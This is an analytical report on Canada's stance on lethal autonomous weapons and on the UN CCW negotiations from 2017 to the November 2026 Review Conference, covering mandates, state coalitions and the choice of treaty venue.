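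How different the two bans would be depends on how much human involvement is enough to keep a weapon from counting as fully autonomous. The officials said people should exercise judgement at many points, from research and procurement through testing and training to target selection, the release of the weapon and the review afterwards. Canada's standard is about as strict as the researchers' "meaningful human control" if it requires judgement at every point, but if only some points are enough, almost no weapon is fully autonomous. The Harpy, for example, would not count, because people designed, bought and tested it and decide where to launch it.

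The commentary supports both readings. The phrase "no room" suggests a weapon with no human involvement at all, which nobody is ever likely to build. But the officials also objected that fully autonomous weapons remove people from "part of their life cycle", and that objection covers a weapon that picks its own targets.

In 2024, more than four years after Trudeau told his foreign minister to work for a ban, the government had still not settled what the ban would cover. When the UN asked member states for their opinions that year, the government's submission, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, proposed that states first agree on what human involvement the law requires, and then on where to draw the line between fully autonomous weapons and other weapons.

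A narrow ban has advantages, and Canada could have asked for negotiations on one, but it did not. At the November 2019 meeting, its diplomats recalled that the CCW had succeeded in the past by "narrowly defining the weapons" it prohibited. They were talking about explosive weapons in towns, but the lesson applies to autonomous weapons too. Even Project Ploughshares reassured the defence department that the ban would cover only weapons "that function without any human control".

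### The government's reasons

Canada gave its main argument against committing to a treaty in its 2024 submission. Officials accepted that a legally binding instrument was one option, but found it unclear "what gaps in the current international framework" it would fill. If the laws of war already forbid weapons without human involvement, a treaty that forbids them again adds little. This argument would be persuasive if states agreed on what those laws require. But officials also proposed that states seek a common understanding of the human involvement the law requires, which implies that they do not have one yet. A treaty is one of the usual ways to close that gap.

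The Canadian government preferred to start with states sharing good practices, and said it would support broad principles adopted by consensus, including a prohibition on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Its main worry was that biased software might misjudge people, for example by gender. Indigenous and civil society groups had raised similar concerns during consultations on the government's feminist foreign policy.

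Canada also had reasons for keeping the subject in the CCW, whose members include the major military powers, the countries whose restraint matters most. The officials thought that autonomy might sometimes make attacks more precise, and they did not want the talks to hamper research with civilian or military benefits. These concerns are reasonable, but the CCW works by consensus, so a country that will discuss the subject only there accepts that Russia or the United States can block an agreement.

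Relations with allies probably matter as well, although the government does not mention them in either document. In 2022, Ploughshares attributed Canada's ambiguity partly to the United States, which wanted a flexible code of conduct while it built more autonomous weapons. The two countries jointly run NORAD, which defends North American airspace, and its commander had said he wanted to use new AI. If a treaty forbade Canadian forces to use autonomous weapons, they might find it difficult to operate alongside an ally that used them. Ploughshares also believed that the defence department was keener than the foreign ministry to keep its options open. Shapiro raised the military concern that Canadian soldiers may one day face an enemy whose weapons decide much faster than people can.

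The alliance does not by itself determine Canada's position, though. Canada led the effort for the landmine treaty, which the United States has never joined, and the two countries kept NORAD. Norway, also a NATO member, asked the CCW in September 2026 to begin negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons.

### Canada in 2026

The Canadian military has adopted a stricter rule for itself than the ban its diplomats support. Under its AI strategy, uses that involve lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", Reevely (2026) reported in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* for the business news site The Logic. In the terminology Shapiro describes, a human "in the loop" authorises the use of force, a human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it, and a fully autonomous weapon has no human in contact with it after launch. Read literally, the strategy forbids Canada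 to let even a supervised weapon kill without human authorisation. The strategy applies only to Canada, and a later government can rewrite it.

Reevely doubted Canada could keep to the rule while the United States and China raced to automate. The Trump administration had just punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Daniel Araya, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, told Reevely that AI was "simply too fast" for humans to mediate and that automated war was inevitable, but he still wanted Canada to broker talks on limits. Leah West, a law expert and former army officer, thought the existing laws of war were adequate, because whoever hands a decision to a machine remains responsible for it. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares pointed to a weakness in any rule about humans in the loop, because software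 can propose more targets than people have time to assess. An officer may therefore approve every strike without assessing most of them.

Stewart's question about where Canadian AI might end up is also still open. Reevely asked Cohere, the country's leading AI company, whether its contracts would keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, and a spokesperson did not answer directly. Parliament has shown little interest. A Commons committee finished taking evidence on AI in Canadian industry in June 2026. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with Mines Action Canada, found that autonomous weapons had come up only once, when Bengio, who wrote the 2017 letter with four others, called for regulation and international cooperation.

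At the UN, Canada has supported more talks but not a treaty. Like Australia, it voted for the 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, though it wanted the resolution to go further on algorithmic bias. In October 2025, Global Affairs Canada (2025) complained of "procedural blockages" in the CCW. A month later, in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the Government of Canada (2025) praised the GGE's "incremental progress" and asked for "meaningful human control where it is required" by the laws of war. Meaningful human control was also the researchers' standard in 2017, but Canada's qualifier makes the requirement depend on existing law.

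In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (July 2026), the legal scholar Craig Martin described this record as "studied ambiguity". He credited the government with substantive work in the GGE, including papers on algorithmic bias and on how regulation might build on the laws of war, and called its posture "understandable". But he objected that Canada had avoided concrete support for new binding rules and had placed no meaningful constraints on its own military. The defence strategy partly answers the second objection, though it is not law. Martin urged Canada to back negotiations on the GGE's draft text, which more than 70 states supported and which he thought closely matched Canada's stated positions. If he is right about the match, Canada's remaining objection was to committing itself to a treaty.

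In September, CCW members met to prepare for the Review Conference. More than two dozen countries spoke in the session on what the GGE should do next, but Canada did not, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Among Canada's allies, New Zealand and Norway wanted negotiations, France was open to them, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan spoke only of continuing the work.

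On 21 November the Review Conference extended the talks for two years without a firm commitment to rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Canada's government had been requesting further discussion within the CCW since 2019, so the result was close to what it had asked for.

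## The campaign for a treaty at the UN, 2017 to 2026

Two more years of talks was far less than most CCW members had wanted. By the middle of the Review Conference, nearly 100 governments favoured negotiating binding rules or were at least open to it, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule states that object. Opponents of a treaty had been relying on that rule since the GGE's early sessions.

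### From principles to a draft text

The GGE began in November 2017 as a forum for discussing "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the UN's *Final report* (2017) on that month's CCW meeting. At the GGE's August 2018 session, many governments pushed for formal negotiations to start the next year, but others opposed this and the group recommended further non-binding talks. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that "any one state can block any progress", in an article that Asymmetric Dialogue reposted as *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). The CCW's annual meeting in November 2018 also failed to agree on a treaty process, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*.

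The governments agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* summarises them as affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Both points were easy to accept, because a government could endorse them and still build any weapon it considered lawful.

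The Review Conference of December 2021 was the campaign's first real chance of a negotiating mandate. Guterres had asked for an "ambitious plan". Russia, India and the United States doubted that a treaty was necessary, diplomatic sources told Reuters (Cyprus Mail, 2021). *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) also listed the United Kingdom and Israel as opponents. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed "major military powers" for frustrating a majority. Members told the GGE only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the UN (2022).

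Two years later, Russia objected to the presence of observers at the CCW's annual meeting, so members had to hold the whole meeting informally and settled its outcome behind closed doors. *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, dismissed the result as "another weak mandate". It was still a step forward, because members now asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN 2025). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing published by Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help draft the contents of one without conceding that there would ever be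 one.

In den Bosch turned the elements into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 governments were still arguing over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, a phrase that serves much the same purpose as the researchers' "meaningful human control". But at the end of that month's session, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). Brazil led the group, which had grown to more than 70 states by March 2026.

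That month in den Bosch told Reuters that progress was urgently needed. Le Poidevin (2026) noted that the members were still discussing only a non-binding text. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the UN transcript, the chair of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference praised the group for reaching consensus on a set of elements. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called the same report "heavily watered-down" and blamed those two countries. Both descriptions may be fair, since reaching consensus usually requires weakening the text. Løvold is not neutral, however, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

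### A smaller ban and a larger coalition

The campaign's aim had changed while the diplomats were drafting. In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on governments to negotiate "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to finish by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Under this combination, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

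According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects the operator cannot predict, and those that deliberately target human beings. An ICRC expert objected that the second kind reduces a human life to data and sensor readings.

The ban the researchers sought in 2017 would cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, because nobody judges its individual targets. Under the ICRC's proposal it would probably be legal, with limits on where and for how long an army could use it, because it targets equipment and behaves fairly predictably. The two-tier approach keeps the researchers' moral objection only where a machine chooses a person as its target, and drops their broader claim that a human must judge every target.

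Any comparison of the campaign's support over time has to allow for this change.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 19 | A ban on autonomous weapons |
| September 2018 | 26 | A ban |
| October 2019 | 29 | A ban |
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving to negotiations in the CCW, based on the rolling text |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | The same |
| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a binding protocol, or being open to it |

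The first three figures count governments that wanted a ban, while the last three count governments willing to negotiate something that might prohibit only a few weapons, so support for the researchers' request did not necessarily grow fivefold. The campaign grew partly by asking for less. Norway, for example, was not among the nineteen, but it asked for negotiations in 2026.

The later figures also need some care. Martin noted that the states behind the rolling text were more than half of the CCW's membership. That is true by a very small margin. The CCW has 128 members, and only 66 of those states belonged to it, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself. The figure of 98 comes from the campaign's announcement halfway through the Review Conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whose headline does not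 distinguish between backing negotiations and being open to them. Some of the press went further. A Swissinfo report, excerpted in Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, said that nearly 100 countries favoured a "legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons".

### Votes in New York

Support has been broadest in the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto. In 2023, Austria and 43 co-sponsors tabled the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which became resolution 78/241. By the ICRC's count, 164 states supported it in committee. A second resolution, 79/62, led to informal consultations the year after it passed, in which countries outside the CCW could take part. In October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for the latest resolution.

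So support in New York was close to its maximum in 2023 and has stayed there. The votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty, since Australia and Canada both voted for the 2023 resolution without backing negotiations. They do show that hardly any government will say publicly that the subject does not matter.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Three months before the conference, the UN and the ICRC said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that members start negotiations. The plan with the most support was for a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states and the ICRC preferred a one-year deadline.

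Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the opening day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations. Russia held up the proceedings that Monday by objecting to the agenda. The dispute, as in 2023, was about the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR.

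The bargaining took place in a closed room, and the fullest account, Løvold's, relies in places on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". There was also a heavily qualified sentence under which the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

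On Friday afternoon a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. Through the evening, the supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another to try to win over Russia and the United States. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and finally the presumption was dropped too.

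At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then the majority had stopped insisting that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection was strange, because the full name of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, an hour before the diplomats emerged, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

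Governments that agree to "elaborate" an instrument promise only to work on it, while agreeing to "negotiate" one carries the expectation that they will bargain towards a text they will adopt. Members have until 2028, and the GGE will meet in March and August 2027. A later CCW meeting would have to decide, again by consensus, whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". This is more accurate for Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had wanted five years and voluntary guidelines, but got two years and an instrument that might yet be binding. By Løvold's account, the last objections of the night came from Russia alone. The Americans may have been content to let the Russians object, but that is a guess.

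### Whether it was progress

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, announced that all 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). He also said the work would establish which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). If so, the two-tier approach survived, although the wording for it was dropped overnight. Switzerland's foreign ministry, which was praising its own ambassador's work, called the mandate "a significant step forward".

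Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as a disappointment, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

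The successive mandates give the optimists some support. In 2021 members asked the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate an instrument. The word "elaborate", which so disappointed campaigners in 2026, had therefore been in the 2021 mandate too, but it now applied to an instrument instead of "possible measures". But each step took two or three years, and members agreed to each one by leaving open whether the rules would be binding. Russia and the United States disagree with the majority on that question, and nothing in the new mandate makes it easier to settle in 2028.

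### Weapons already in use

Delay does more harm now than it did in 2017, when the researchers hoped for a ban before the weapons arrived. Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that autonomous weapons now cause casualties every day in Ukraine. Martin thinks that armies have "arguably" used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

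Other accounts are more cautious. The Associated Press reported activists' claim that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places, and added that they had not been widely deployed. Foulkes wrote that humans were still in control, "albeit very remotely". She also cited a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but people were flying those drones or sending them to their targets, so the figure is more relevant to drones in general than to autonomous weapons.

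Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. If that remains true, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still be pre-emptive, though it is too late for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons in general.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Within hours of the decision, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere." Before the 2021 conference, the campaign group Article 36 had already written in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* that states should begin negotiations either in the CCW or independently.

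The landmine treaty is the obvious model for negotiating a ban outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. Axworthy then invited willing governments to Ottawa, and fourteen months later more than 120 of them signed a ban. The precedent for staying in the CCW is its ban on blinding lasers, which members adopted by consensus in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. But armies had little need of blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons, as Blanchard explains, can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. Because the CCW needs every military power to agree, it is better suited to banning weapons that none of them badly wants than to banning autonomous weapons.

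The usual reply is that a treaty without the major military powers would bind few of the countries that matter. This objection is serious if the treaty is meant to stop an arms race, but much less serious if it is meant to renounce something wrong in itself.

The landmine treaty has become less reassuring. Burkhalter noted in Swissinfo in September 2026 that several countries had recently withdrawn from it. They include Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, and Russia never joined. The treaty had worked well among countries that did not expect to fight a non-member. The General Assembly could also launch negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

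An outside treaty could still be useful even if the United States and Russia stayed out, because it could oblige its members to control the companies that make and sell autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expects these weapons to spread to criminal groups and individuals, because they are easy to buy or even to build.

Blanchard objects to framing the choice as "ban or bust". He and a colleague found that policymakers were privately weighing many options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law, and he suggests that states may agree on more than they realise. Some of those policymakers see even a non-binding text as a foundation for later law, while others fear that a weak one would prevent anything better. The November conference is some evidence against his suggestion about unrecognised agreement. Governments had agreed on a set of elements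 in September, so they already knew much of what they had in common, and Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate".

Governments that moved negotiations outside the CCW would at least have a draft to work from, but it is harder to say how many would do so. In September 2025, 42 states offered to negotiate "within the CCW", and later counts have measured support for a protocol there. Nobody has yet counted the governments that would sign a treaty without Russia and the United States.
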